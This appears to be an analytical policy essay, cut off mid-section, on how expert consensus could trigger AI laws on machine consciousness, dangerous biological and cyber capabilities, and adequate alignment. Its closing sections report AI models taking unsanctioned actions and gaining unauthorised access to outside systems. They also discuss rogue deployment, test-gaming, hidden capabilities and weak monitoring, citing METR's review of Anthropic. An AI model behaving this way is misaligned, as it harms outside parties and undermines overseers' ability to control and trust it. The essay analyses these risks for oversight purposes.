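Public opinion seems to respond little to progress in AI. Sentience Institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026) reports that 17 per cent of Americans think some current AI systems are sentient, compared with 18 per cent in 2021. It also reports 69 per cent support for banning the creation of sentient AI, whereas only 31 per cent of the public in Dreksler's survey agreed with a government ban on AI with subjective experience. The surveys were two years apart and used different samples and wording, so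 neither figure establishes a settled majority.

### A model in place of a vote

Shiller and colleagues, most of them at the research group Rethink Priorities, tried to assess the evidence without first choosing a theory. Their model combines 13 "stances" on consciousness, from established scientific theories to the informal view that anything that seems like a person is probably conscious. It uses 206 indicators, such as whether a system represents itself or is made of carbon. Sixteen experts estimated how likely large language models from 2024 were to have these indicators, though only six gave estimates for all of them.

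Each stance starts from a one-in-six probability that a system is conscious and adjusts it according to the indicators that matter on that view. The average result was 8 per cent for the 2024 models, 47 per cent for chickens, 85 per cent for humans and 0.6 per cent for ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. Weighting the stances by how plausible 13 consciousness experts found them left the figure for the 2024 models at 8 per cent.

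Shiller and colleagues warn against concluding that those models had an 8 per cent chance of being conscious, because the starting figure of one in six was largely arbitrary. The adjustment follows Bayes' rule:

final odds = starting odds × strength of the evidence

A starting probability of one in six is odds of 1 to 5. The stance based on cognitive complexity, which was the most favourable to the models, gave a final probability of 57 per cent, so the evidence multiplied the odds by about 6.6. The stance based on similarity to living things gave 2 per cent, so the evidence divided the odds by about ten. The table applies those two multipliers to other starting points.

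| Starting probability | Final probability, cognitive complexity | Final probability, biological similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 0.1% |
| 17% (one in six) | 57% | 2% |
| 50% | 87% | 9% |

Four of these six cases would trigger a law with a 5 per cent cut-off, even though the evidence about the AI systems is the same in all six.

The average of 8 per cent is therefore a poor measure of agreement, and more data about behaviour may not bring the stances together. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) attributes the split to the level at which each theory locates consciousness, such as computation or biology. Greater capability in a chatbot would be more evidence of consciousness under computational theories, but not under biological ones, because the chatbot would be no more alive.

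*The state of AI consciousness research* describes a newer attempt, by Berg and Patrick Butlin, in which AI models score anonymised descriptions of other systems against six theories. A coding agent scored only slightly below fish and bees. The scores measure whether a system has the properties the theories mention, so they would mean little if all six theories were wrong. The full figures are not yet published.

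### The letter about integrated information theory

Consciousness researchers also disagree about which theories count as science. Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004, identifies consciousness with a system's power to affect itself as a whole, beyond what its parts do separately. The theory implies that ordinary digital computers have almost no consciousness, whatever programs they run, and that a suitable grid of simple logic gates could be conscious even while inactive.

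In June 2023, researchers announced the results of an experiment testing predictions from integrated information theory and global workspace theory. The results were mixed, but some news coverage presented integrated information theory as a leading, well-tested account. That September, 124 researchers, including Fleming and the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux, signed an open letter calling the theory pseudoscience.

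The signatories argued that the experiment had tested only side predictions, some of which did not depend on the theory's central claims. They thought the theory as a whole was not yet testable. They also worried about the consequences of presenting it as established, because it has implications for coma patients, embryos and AI.

The philosopher David Chalmers, who has doubts about the theory, replied that the label was like "dropping a nuclear bomb over a regional dispute" and would damage the whole field. Tononi and colleagues argued in 2025 that the theory makes testable predictions and has inspired a way to detect consciousness in unresponsive patients. A useful test for patients doesn't show that logic gates can be conscious, but no rival theory has had its central claim directly confirmed either.

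Like other petitions, the letter doesn't show what share of the field agreed with it. But the dispute would matter a great deal to anyone choosing a panel. Suppose 18 of 30 members accept that an AI running on ordinary computer chips could be conscious, and five of the 12 who disagree do so because they accept integrated information theory. Agreement is 60 per cent. If the organisers exclude those five as pseudoscientists, it rises to 72 per cent and crosses a two-thirds threshold.

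### How crabs and octopuses entered the law

An expert review has changed which animals UK law treats as sentient. In May 2021 the UK government introduced an animal sentience bill that covered only vertebrates. It had also commissioned a team at the London School of Economics, led by the philosopher Jonathan Birch, to review the evidence on sentience in two groups of invertebrates, decapod crustaceans (such as crabs and lobsters) and cephalopods (such as octopuses and squid).

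The five reviewers examined more than 300 studies. They looked for eight kinds of evidence:

- receptors that detect harmful stimuli
- brain regions that combine information from different senses
- connections between the two
- responses that change when the animal receives an anaesthetic or painkiller
- trade-offs between avoiding harm and gaining a reward
- flexible self-protection, such as guarding a wound
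- learning to associate harm with something else, beyond simple habituation
- signs that an injured animal values pain relief

The team also stated how confident it was that each group of animals met each criterion. High confidence that a group met seven or more criteria counted as very strong evidence of sentience, five or six as strong evidence, and three or four as substantial evidence. The evidence was very strong for octopuses, strong for true crabs, and substantial for lobsters and crayfish. Some gaps in the evidence existed only because nobody had done the research, so the team recommended protecting all decapods and cephalopods instead of just the best-studied species.

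The government amended its bill in November 2021, the month the review appeared, and the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act became law in April 2022. *When Should We Protect AI?* (Mikeda, 2026) cites the Act as an example of precautionary reasoning becoming enforceable policy, which is a little generous. The Act created a committee that reports on whether ministers have paid proper attention to the welfare of sentient animals, and ministers must respond to Parliament within three months, but it did not ban boiling lobsters alive.

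The review also applied its thresholds to evidence rather than to expert consensus, which it did not measure. Ministers chose to act on the conclusions of five people without asking what percentage of zoologists agreed. It succeeded partly because the criteria were clear enough for outsiders to follow and dispute.

Much of that evidence has no good equivalent for AI. Octopuses and crabs have neurons and share distant ancestors with humans, so researchers have some reason to think that similar responses have similar causes. In a 2021 experiment by the biologist Robyn Crook, octopuses avoided a chamber where they had received an injection of acid, and preferred one where they had later received a local anaesthetic. A language model could learn to describe or imitate such responses from human writing about pain, which the octopuses could not have done.

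Geoff Keeling, Winnie Street and colleagues tested language models with a version of the trade-off criterion, in a game where some options came with a warning of pain. According to *The state of AI consciousness research*, models gave up points to avoid the pain, and gave up more when the prompt described it as more intense. Such behaviour would be useful evidence of feeling in a crab, but in a language model it may only reflect how people respond to the word "pain". Birch and the philosopher Kristin Andrews use the term "gaming problem" for this difficulty, that a system trained on human text can reproduce the signs of feeling without having any feelings.

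### Birch's precautions

In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), Birch turned the approach into a general framework. Experts would first decide whether a being is a "sentience candidate". This status requires evidence of a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and enough knowledge to design sensible precautions. A being can qualify without expert consensus that it is sentient, provided that the case for its sentience falls within a zone of reasonable disagreement.

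Citizens' panels, rather than experts, would then decide which precautions were proportionate. Birch wants them to ask whether a measure is acceptable in principle, adequate to the risk, no more burdensome than necessary, and consistent with how society treats similar risks.

This division of labour suits AI well because it separates the second of the four questions from the fourth. It also makes a consensus trigger more realistic, since a panel might agree that the possibility of a system being conscious is serious enough to investigate, even if it could never agree that the system is conscious.

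The difficult part is deciding which disagreements are reasonable. The signatories of the 2023 letter would presumably put integrated information theory outside the zone of reasonable disagreement, but the theory's supporters would disagree. A citizens' panel might also refuse protection even if experts recommended it, since 85 per cent of Americans in the Sentience Institute survey wanted AI to be subservient to humans. Birch could fairly reply that democratic decisions on any subject carry the risk of rejecting expert advice.

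### Acting on a small chance

Jeff Sebo and Robert Long propose a much lower threshold. They argue that people should give some moral consideration to any being with a non-negligible chance of being conscious, and that some AI systems will have such a chance by 2030. They count one in a thousand as non-negligible. According to Caviola and Saad, Sebo and Long think the true probability is much higher and chose that figure to be generous to sceptics.

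AI researchers typically want far more certainty than Sebo and Long do. In Dreksler's survey, the median researcher would need to be 65 per cent confident that a system had subjective experience before giving it any moral consideration. The researchers' median probability that such a system already existed was 1 per cent, which is above Sebo and Long's threshold of 0.1 per cent but far below their own.

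The cost rule helps to explain the gap. A threshold of 0.1 per cent makes sense if neglecting a conscious system is 999 times as bad as giving needless consideration to one that feels nothing, and a threshold of 65 per cent makes sense if neglect is only about half as bad. The threshold depends heavily on what consideration involves. Anthropic lets its Claude models end abusive conversations, which barely affects users. A ban on deleting or retraining models would be a much heavier burden, and almost nobody would accept it for a one-in-a-thousand chance that the models are conscious.

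Sebo and Long's approach also relies on people being able to tell a chance of one in a thousand from one in a million. In the earlier table, the biological stance gives exactly the threshold of 0.1 per cent if the starting probability is 1 per cent. Someone who started at 0.5 per cent would fall below the threshold after seeing the same evidence.

A small chance that a model is conscious is harder to handle when many copies are running. If a company runs a million copies of a model that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being conscious, the expected number of conscious copies is 1,000, although the most likely number is zero. Supporters treat the expected number as a reason for caution, while critics object that this reasoning would require society to pay attention to any sufficiently popular product on almost no evidence.

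### Duties that grow with the evidence

Mikeda proposes increasing the duties on developers as evidence accumulates on five dimensions: consciousness, good and bad feelings, self-monitoring, a continuing sense of self, and agency. Weak evidence would require developers to document their design decisions. Stronger evidence would require ethical review and welfare monitoring, and the strongest would require something close to full protection. Mikeda applies this to Replika, a companion chatbot, and finds that its memory of past conversations is enough to trigger the lowest level of duties. The developer would have to keep records and be open with users about the nature of the system's emotional responses.

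Small steps limit the harm from each mistake, but the scheme still needs a rule for combining the evidence. Mikeda offers one rule that requires evidence of consciousness before anything else counts, and another that counts how many dimensions an agent satisfies. Under the counting rule, an agent with a memory, some self-monitoring and goals of its own could reach the second of four stages without any evidence that it feels anything, while under the first rule it would stay at zero. A law would have to specify which rule applies and who does the scoring.

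### The case for leaving the question alone

Protecting AI systems that feel nothing could harm people. Respondents to Caviola and Saad's survey pointed out that welfare protections might limit developers' ability to monitor AI systems or shut them down. Hoel and Aguirre think granting AI systems personhood would be disastrous, partly because people could lose control of them. This is a strong argument against early legal rights, but a much weaker one against keeping records or funding research, which don't stop anyone from switching a system off.

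Others object to giving the subject any attention. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, has called research on AI welfare "premature, and frankly dangerous". The Brookings article more mildly argues that bias, disinformation and weapons deserve the money more. But it also warns that waiting too long would be dangerous, because an industry that depends on using AI systems as tools would be hard to reform. Funding a few researchers costs little compared with what companies spend on AI, so the argument about scarce resources is stronger against a large public programme than a small one.

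Adam Bales and Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind suspect that the dispute may continue whatever scientists find. *The state of AI consciousness research* replies that policy has never needed unanimity, and that evidence can still shift informed opinion. Legislators may act without waiting for unanimity or more evidence. Bills in several US states would deny AI systems legal personhood, and some would declare that AI systems cannot be conscious, a claim on which no panel has agreed.

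## Measuring agreement on dangerous capabilities

Dangerous capabilities, the abilities of an AI system that could enable severe harm, are a better subject for an expert vote than AI consciousness, which nobody can check. Testers can quickly find out, for example, whether a chatbot can spot the mistake in a virology experiment. If panel members predict in January what score the best system will reach on such a test by June, everyone can see in June who was close, so the organisers can use these predictions as seed questions.

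A score shows only what a system did on certain questions under certain conditions. Whether that makes a deadly outbreak more likely depends on how many people want to cause one, what equipment they have and what stops them now. Testers could check the water law's claim on a replica of a utility's controls, but no test could show how many utilities criminals would then attack, so that estimate still needs judgement.

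### Virologists and a missed date

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) describes a study that tried to connect AI test scores with harm. The researchers worked with the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to get accurate predictions from people. Their panel had 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. The median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent a year. The median rose to 1.5 per cent on the assumption that AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments.

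The median respondent did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's o3 model had matched them by April 2025, within months of the survey.

The experts were wrong about the date, but they would probably have accepted o3's score if they had seen it. The error matters most for a law that waits for experts to notice a change. A government that scheduled its first vote using their forecast would have held it about five years late. If the law had set a threshold of 1 per cent and asked experts for the current risk, their answer of 0.3 per cent would not have triggered it, even though one test result was enough to raise their own estimate above the threshold.

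A drafter could avoid this by asking experts in advance how a given score would change their estimate, and applying the answer as soon as a system reaches that score. But these conditional estimates can be rough. The median expert gave a risk of 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make living influenza virus. This was lower than the estimate for AI matching virologists on a written test, which sounds far less dangerous.

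The study was more useful on what the law should do. In the influenza scenario, the median estimate fell from 1.25 to 0.4 per cent on the assumption that AI companies made their safeguards harder to bypass and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders.

### What happened in the laboratory

A later trial tested whether AI helps people do laboratory work. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly gave some access to several language models from summer 2025, while the others had only the internet. All three core tasks were completed by 5.2 per cent of those with AI and 6.6 per cent of the rest. If the groups were about equal in size, those percentages represent four and five people, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit.

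For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people to predict the result. The median forecast for the group with AI was 27 per cent. Virologists were the least accurate, at 40 per cent, while superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, said 16 per cent. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

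Experts had therefore underestimated AI on the written test and overestimated it in the laboratory. A government can't correct for both mistakes by assuming that experts always err in the same direction.

The 77 forecasters also gave a median estimate of 0.3 per cent for the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028. By the time of their survey, o3 had already matched the virologists, which the earlier panel had predicted would raise the risk to 1.5 per cent. The two panels had different members, and some of the second may not have known about o3. Still, the second survey defined a major outbreak slightly more broadly, which should have raised its estimate. People may react less to a test result than they predict in advance.

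Of the 65 forecasters who answered a second time after learning the trial's outcome, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them. The answers also moved closer together. But the forecasters had seen each other's predictions as well as the result, so some of the new agreement could be herding.

The same forecasters estimated the risk given different results from future trials. If a quarter of novices succeeded with AI, against 5 per cent without it, their median estimate would be 0.7 per cent. If half succeeded with AI, it would be 1.3 per cent. These estimates are a better basis for a trigger than a written test alone, because a laboratory trial measures something closer to the harm. However, the results of an eight-week trial may be out of date by the time people read them.

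### Keeping score

The institute now runs a standing panel, LEAP, which surveys experts, superforecasters and the public every month (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The panel includes computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers. Participants give numerical forecasts and their reasons, and the organisers ask about outcomes that can be checked later. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports forecasts from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

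The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament allows a longer comparison because it collected predictions in 2022, from 169 experts and superforecasters, on AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the predictions on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that now have answers.

The table combines results from both projects. The outcomes for mathematics, revenue and work come from Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

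| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| When will AI reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad? (2022) | Experts gave the actual outcome an 8.6% chance, superforecasters 2.3% | July 2025 |
| Will AI solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics? (2025) | Experts: 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 | OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September 2026 |
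| How long a software task, measured by the time an expert needs, will AI complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026? (spring 2026) | Experts: 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| What will OpenAI and Anthropic earn between them, at an annual rate, by the end of 2026? | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| What share of work tasks will AI assist by the end of 2025? | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |

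Todd, a member of LEAP, concludes that almost everyone underestimated AI. He had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI could arrive by 2030, so he has a reason to favour this conclusion, but he also reports his own misses, including the 7 per cent chance he gave to AI solving a famous mathematics problem by the end of 2027. Most forecasters were right, however, that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

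Other forecasts did better. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, checked a survey's predictions for 2025 and found the median close to the result on four of five tests. On the fifth, Cybench, which tests hacking skill, the median was 20 percentage points too low. That error matters most for designing a trigger, because hacking is a dangerous capability.

Whether a forecast counts as correct depends on its exact wording. Forecasters who doubted that AI would soon solve a Millennium problem pointed out that the prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award. Anyone who waited for the prize would record AI's 2026 solution in 2028 or later. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert saw a 50 per cent chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030.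 Two days after the survey closed in June, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count because the models had already been released.

### The 23 per cent that was not a probability

The wording of LEAP's first report had a more serious problem. The report described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and stated that experts gave the rapid scenario a 23 per cent chance. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (Bouchard, 2025) objected that people had to choose one of the three scenarios, with no option for "none of these". The 23 per cent could therefore be at most the chance that the rapid scenario would fit best, even if it fitted badly.

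Critics then noticed that the question asked what percentage of LEAP's members would pick each scenario in 2030, not how probable each scenario was. Someone certain that 23 per cent would pick "rapid" would also be certain that another scenario would win, because the other two would share 77 per cent and one of them would have at least 38.5 per cent. The institute corrected the wording of its report.

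This mistake might have triggered a law that restricted AI at a 20 per cent chance of rapid progress. The institute had a good reason for asking the question that way, since doing so gives a vague scenario a definite answer that someone can check. But the organisers of a trigger should publish the exact question and have an outsider confirm that the reported number answers it.

### How fast opinions move

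LEAP's members changed their views slowly during a period of rapid AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers given nine months apart on how important AI will be by 2040. The answers use a ten-level scale on which credit cards are level 7 and electricity is level 8. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and 74 per cent of participants moved by no more than one level.

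The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group known for its *AI 2027* scenario, changed its forecasts much faster. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, every author expected AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slowed development. Previously, even the author with the earliest forecast had given only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. The main new evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up one company's research.

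The two groups answered different questions, and a few people who follow the field closely may overreact as easily as a large panel may underreact. Todd cites the AI Futures Project's own estimate that events have moved 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in *AI 2027*, which would be a good record for a scenario many people considered extreme. A vote taken in January may not reflect what the same experts think in November, so a law that uses the vote as a trigger should let new evidence prompt an early one.

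### Good forecasters may not know the risk

In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their estimates of existential risk were all close to zero. Scores on near-term predictions therefore give little guidance on whom to believe about catastrophe.

This limits the use of performance weights. Organisers could fairly give more weight to members who predict test scores well when the question is about test scores, but nothing in the tournament supports giving them extra weight on whether a score will lead to mass deaths. These results are early, and more of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030.

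Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and the median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's. Individuals also did no better than two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Such rules do well on rare events and slow trends, which many of the questions concerned, but predicting no change would have worked very poorly for AI. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general.

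### Following a score to a loss

Some researchers ask experts to predict each step between a test result and its consequences. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, worked with the institute on a pilot about AI that automates AI research. For several hypothetical test results, eight experts and ten superforecasters predicted how much progress would speed up and how that would affect society.

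SaferAI, a non-profit that works on measuring AI risk, has done the most detailed work on hacking. In a 2025 pilot by Malcolm Murray and colleagues, experts used Cybench results to estimate probabilities in a cyberattack scenario. A larger SaferAI report that year, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of cyberattacks. Human experts in Delphi studies, and AI models imitating experts, estimated how an AI with a given test score would affect the number of attackers, how often they attack and succeed, and how much damage they do. A simulation then combined these estimates by repeatedly drawing random values from each range, which produced a spread of possible losses.

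The invented figures below show the arithmetic for one kind of attack.

| Step | Without the AI system | If it reaches a certain score |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 200 | 250 |
| Attacks per group each year | 10 | 12 |
| Share of attacks that succeed | 2% | 3% |
| Loss per successful attack | $5 million | $5 million |
| Expected yearly loss | $200 million | $450 million |

The method shows exactly where experts disagree. One expert might think that AI draws new people into crime, while another thinks that it only makes existing criminals more successful, and police records could help settle the question. The method's weakness is that errors at each step multiply. If the true increase at each of the three steps were half what the experts estimated, the loss would be about $309 million, with $109 million due to the AI system instead of the estimated $250 million.

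LEAP's experts made a broader, checkable forecast of the same kind. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025. The median expert expects $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. The difference gives legislators a rough idea of how much harm is at stake, although it doesn't separate AI's effect from other changes that might accompany rapid progress.

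### What experts want from thresholds

In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked experts how such thresholds should work. They invited 379 people in autumn 2024, mostly from an expert network run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, and 166 took part. Respondents rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). A public consultation with open questions drew 45 participants, at least three of whom also took the survey.

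The experts agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify whether a system has crossed a threshold (average score 1.56), and almost as strongly that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54). They firmly rejected letting AI companies set thresholds alone (−1.43) and mildly opposed letting governments do so alone (−0.42). Most wanted several kinds of threshold for different purposes, and wanted companies to disclose any breach.

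Experts agreed less where a threshold would have definite consequences. Their opinions varied most on whether to define any thresholds by training compute, the amount of computing used to train a system, and second most on whether crossing a capability threshold should help decide if development must pause. They agreed that thresholds need a justification but not on what would justify one. Almost a third took no side on whether thresholds should be numerical.

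Private-sector respondents were also less supportive of a proposal that companies notify an independent public body when a system crosses a capability threshold, averaging 0.5 compared with 1.33 for everyone else. The survey had no question on whether thresholds are a good idea, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that its questions may have implied that they are. Its results are therefore most useful to someone who has already decided to write a threshold into law.

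### Three triggers for one ability

Three hypothetical laws would each limit an AI system's help with dangerous biology to vetted customers. Under the first, the limits begin when a system matches the virologists' test score. Under the second, a panel assesses the yearly risk of a major epidemic once a year, regardless of test scores, and the limits begin if two thirds of its members put that risk above 1 per cent. Under the third, the panel is called when a system matches the virologists' score, and has 30 days to make the same assessment.

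| Trigger | What it would have done in 2025 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Score alone | Imposed limits in April | Fires even if the score makes little practical difference |
| Consensus alone | Probably stayed silent, since the median risk was 0.3% | Waits for experts to notice, and for the next vote |
| Score, then panel | Required an answer by May | Misses whatever either the test or the panel misses |

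Using a test score alone as the trigger is quick and predictable, and nobody has to persuade a panel. But the laboratory trial suggests that this trigger could have restricted researchers for little benefit, at least with 2025 models. Companies can also train a system for the test, or test it half-heartedly to keep its score below the threshold, and a score can't reflect abilities that nobody thought to test.

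A panel can consider things a test leaves out, such as safeguards or how hard it is to buy the ingredients. But its members can also share a mistake. The experts who expected AI to need another five years broadly agreed with each other, and their agreement would have delayed the limits.

Requiring both the test score and the panel's confirmation should prevent many false triggers but miss more dangerous systems. Suppose the test flags 90 per cent of dangerous systems and 30 per cent of safe ones, and the panel confirms 80 per cent of the flagged systems that are dangerous and 20 per cent of those that are safe. The third law would then catch 72 per cent of dangerous systems and restrict only 6 per cent of safe ones. If missing a dangerous system is twenty times as bad as restricting a safe one, the third law does less harm than the score alone only when fewer than about one in sixteen tested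 systems are dangerous.

The drafter can reduce that drawback by having the limits begin on the day a model's score reaches the threshold and end only when the panel finds the risk low enough, so that they stay in place if the panel is late or divided. An independent body should run the test with unpublished questions, because under this rule a developer gains a lot by scoring just below the threshold. Panel members should also be able to call a vote without any score, much as the EU's panel can send an alert on suspicion alone, since there may be no test for the next dangerous capability.

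## Measuring agreement on whether alignment is adequate

A laboratory trial or a hacking test can show that an AI system is able to do something dangerous. Before lifting a restriction, a panel might have to agree that a system won't do such things even when it can, which is harder to show. "Alignment is adequate" is too vague a claim for that vote, because an agent that writes the code for its own successor needs to be much more reliable than a chatbot that helps with homework.

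### A claim narrow enough to vote on

Organisations that assess AI systems already limit what they claim. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) covers only the models Anthropic had deployed by summer 2025, and only the risk that those models' own misaligned actions would contribute substantially to a catastrophe. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses one danger, "rogue deployment", in which AI agents run without the developer's knowledge or permission. It covers four companies over one month.

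A law with a loosening trigger might put this question to its panel:

> Suppose the developer uses version 4.1 of its model only as a coding and research agent inside the company, with the safeguards on the attached list. What is the probability that unauthorised actions the model takes in the next six months will cause at least 1,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage, then or later?

The law would treat alignment as adequate for that use if at least two thirds of the members answered below 1 per cent.

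The question specifies a model version because further training can change how a model behaves, so version 4.2 would need another vote. It specifies a use and a list of safeguards because the same model could do far more harm if it controlled a power grid, or if the company switched off its monitoring. The word "unauthorised" excludes harm caused by a criminal who gets the model to follow instructions, which is a matter of dangerous capability. The question gives figures for deaths and damage so that members don't apply their own definitions of catastrophe.

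The six-month limit applies only to the model's actions, because a model could hide a flaw in its successor that causes harm years later. The period is not longer because the evidence goes out of date quickly. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" between its first two reports, and the second covered only February to July.

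The 1 per cent cut-off makes sense if wrongly lifting the restriction would be 99 times as bad as wrongly keeping it. But the cut-off applies to each system separately. If ten systems each had an independent 1 per cent risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be almost 10 per cent. Legislators might therefore want a lower cut-off, but experts struggle to tell one very small probability from another.

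Nobody could write a question this precise about superintelligence today, because there is no version to name and no list of safeguards. A panel deciding whether to end a ban would have to judge a method for building a system that doesn't exist.

### Why good behaviour proves little

Suppose testers run a model n times and see no serious misbehaviour. If the model's true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives

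p ≈ 3/n

so 3,000 clean runs rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, a failure rate above one in a thousand. A model that performs a million tasks a day could still fail 1,000 times a day. A single well-documented failure, by contrast, can be enough to persuade a panel that a system is dangerous. This is why a loosening trigger needs so much more evidence than a tightening one.

The calculation also assumes that the model behaves in use as it does in tests. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled way to measure whether powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests.

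Real records are not clean. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. Those conditions make the result a poor guide to ordinary use, but they show how much a claim about alignment depends on which safeguards it lists.

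Rare failures may matter more than typical behaviour. Rohan Subramani, in *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?* (RohanS, 2026), gives about a 90 per cent chance that current systems do roughly what people intend on the vast majority of inputs. He still believes that misalignment could carry more than a 10 per cent risk of existential catastrophe even if every future system met that standard. Owen Cotton-Barratt, in the same discussion, thinks most of the danger comes from systems whose goals are consistently bad. The two could agree completely about how today's models behave and still vote differently on whether that behaviour is adequate.

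The hardest step is extending a judgement about current systems to more capable ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones. One reason for the difference is that people can still check most of what today's models do. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, makes a similar point in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. Once models surpass their human supervisors, they will increasingly supply the feedback used to train later models. A good record before that change might not predict how models behave after it.

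Companies also hold much of the evidence, and they can overlook it themselves. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts and in July disclosed three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The search had missed a set of transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth case, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. A panel that voted at the end of July would not have known about the January case.

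### METR's verdict on Anthropic

A review published in October 2026 gives an example of careful expert judgement on alignment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), released that August, argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. Anthropic based this argument on eight claims, including that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour was "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophe from most other kinds of misalignment. The company also listed ways it could be wrong, such as its models recognising tests more often than it believed or their behaviour changing suddenly as they grew larger.

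Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, but their main reason was that the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less trust in Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

They were much more critical of Anthropic's argument. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. A finding of low risk is weak evidence if the method would probably have produced it even when the risk was higher.

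METR read an internal version of the report, which included examples missing from the public version. Those examples made the reviewers think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so a panel that read only the public version would probably have been too confident in the monitoring.

Jurkovic and colleagues call their review "relatively lightweight", and they based it only on the internal report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but it made no redactions. METR made minor changes after Anthropic commented but kept all its conclusions.

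METR would have voted yes on whether the risk was low, but no on whether Anthropic had shown it to be low. A trigger for loosening restrictions that used only the first vote would count METR as supporting the change, even though its main reason for agreeing that the risk was low would no longer hold once Anthropic built a more capable model. Each member's ballot should therefore include the probability of harm, whether the developer's evidence is good enough to support that estimate, and what the member's answer mainly depends on.

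METR had separated the two judgements before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. The reviewers agreed, but wrote that they would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone. Other evidence, including METR's own tests, persuaded them.

METR's November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the same danger in the models of mid-July. The evaluators again agreed that the risk was low, but thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own early-warning threshold. METR published it alongside its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which the evaluators had much greater access. This time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative,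 to avoid helping its competitors. That concern is legitimate, but the redactions leave everyone else relying on METR's account of the evidence.

### Safety cases and confidence in them

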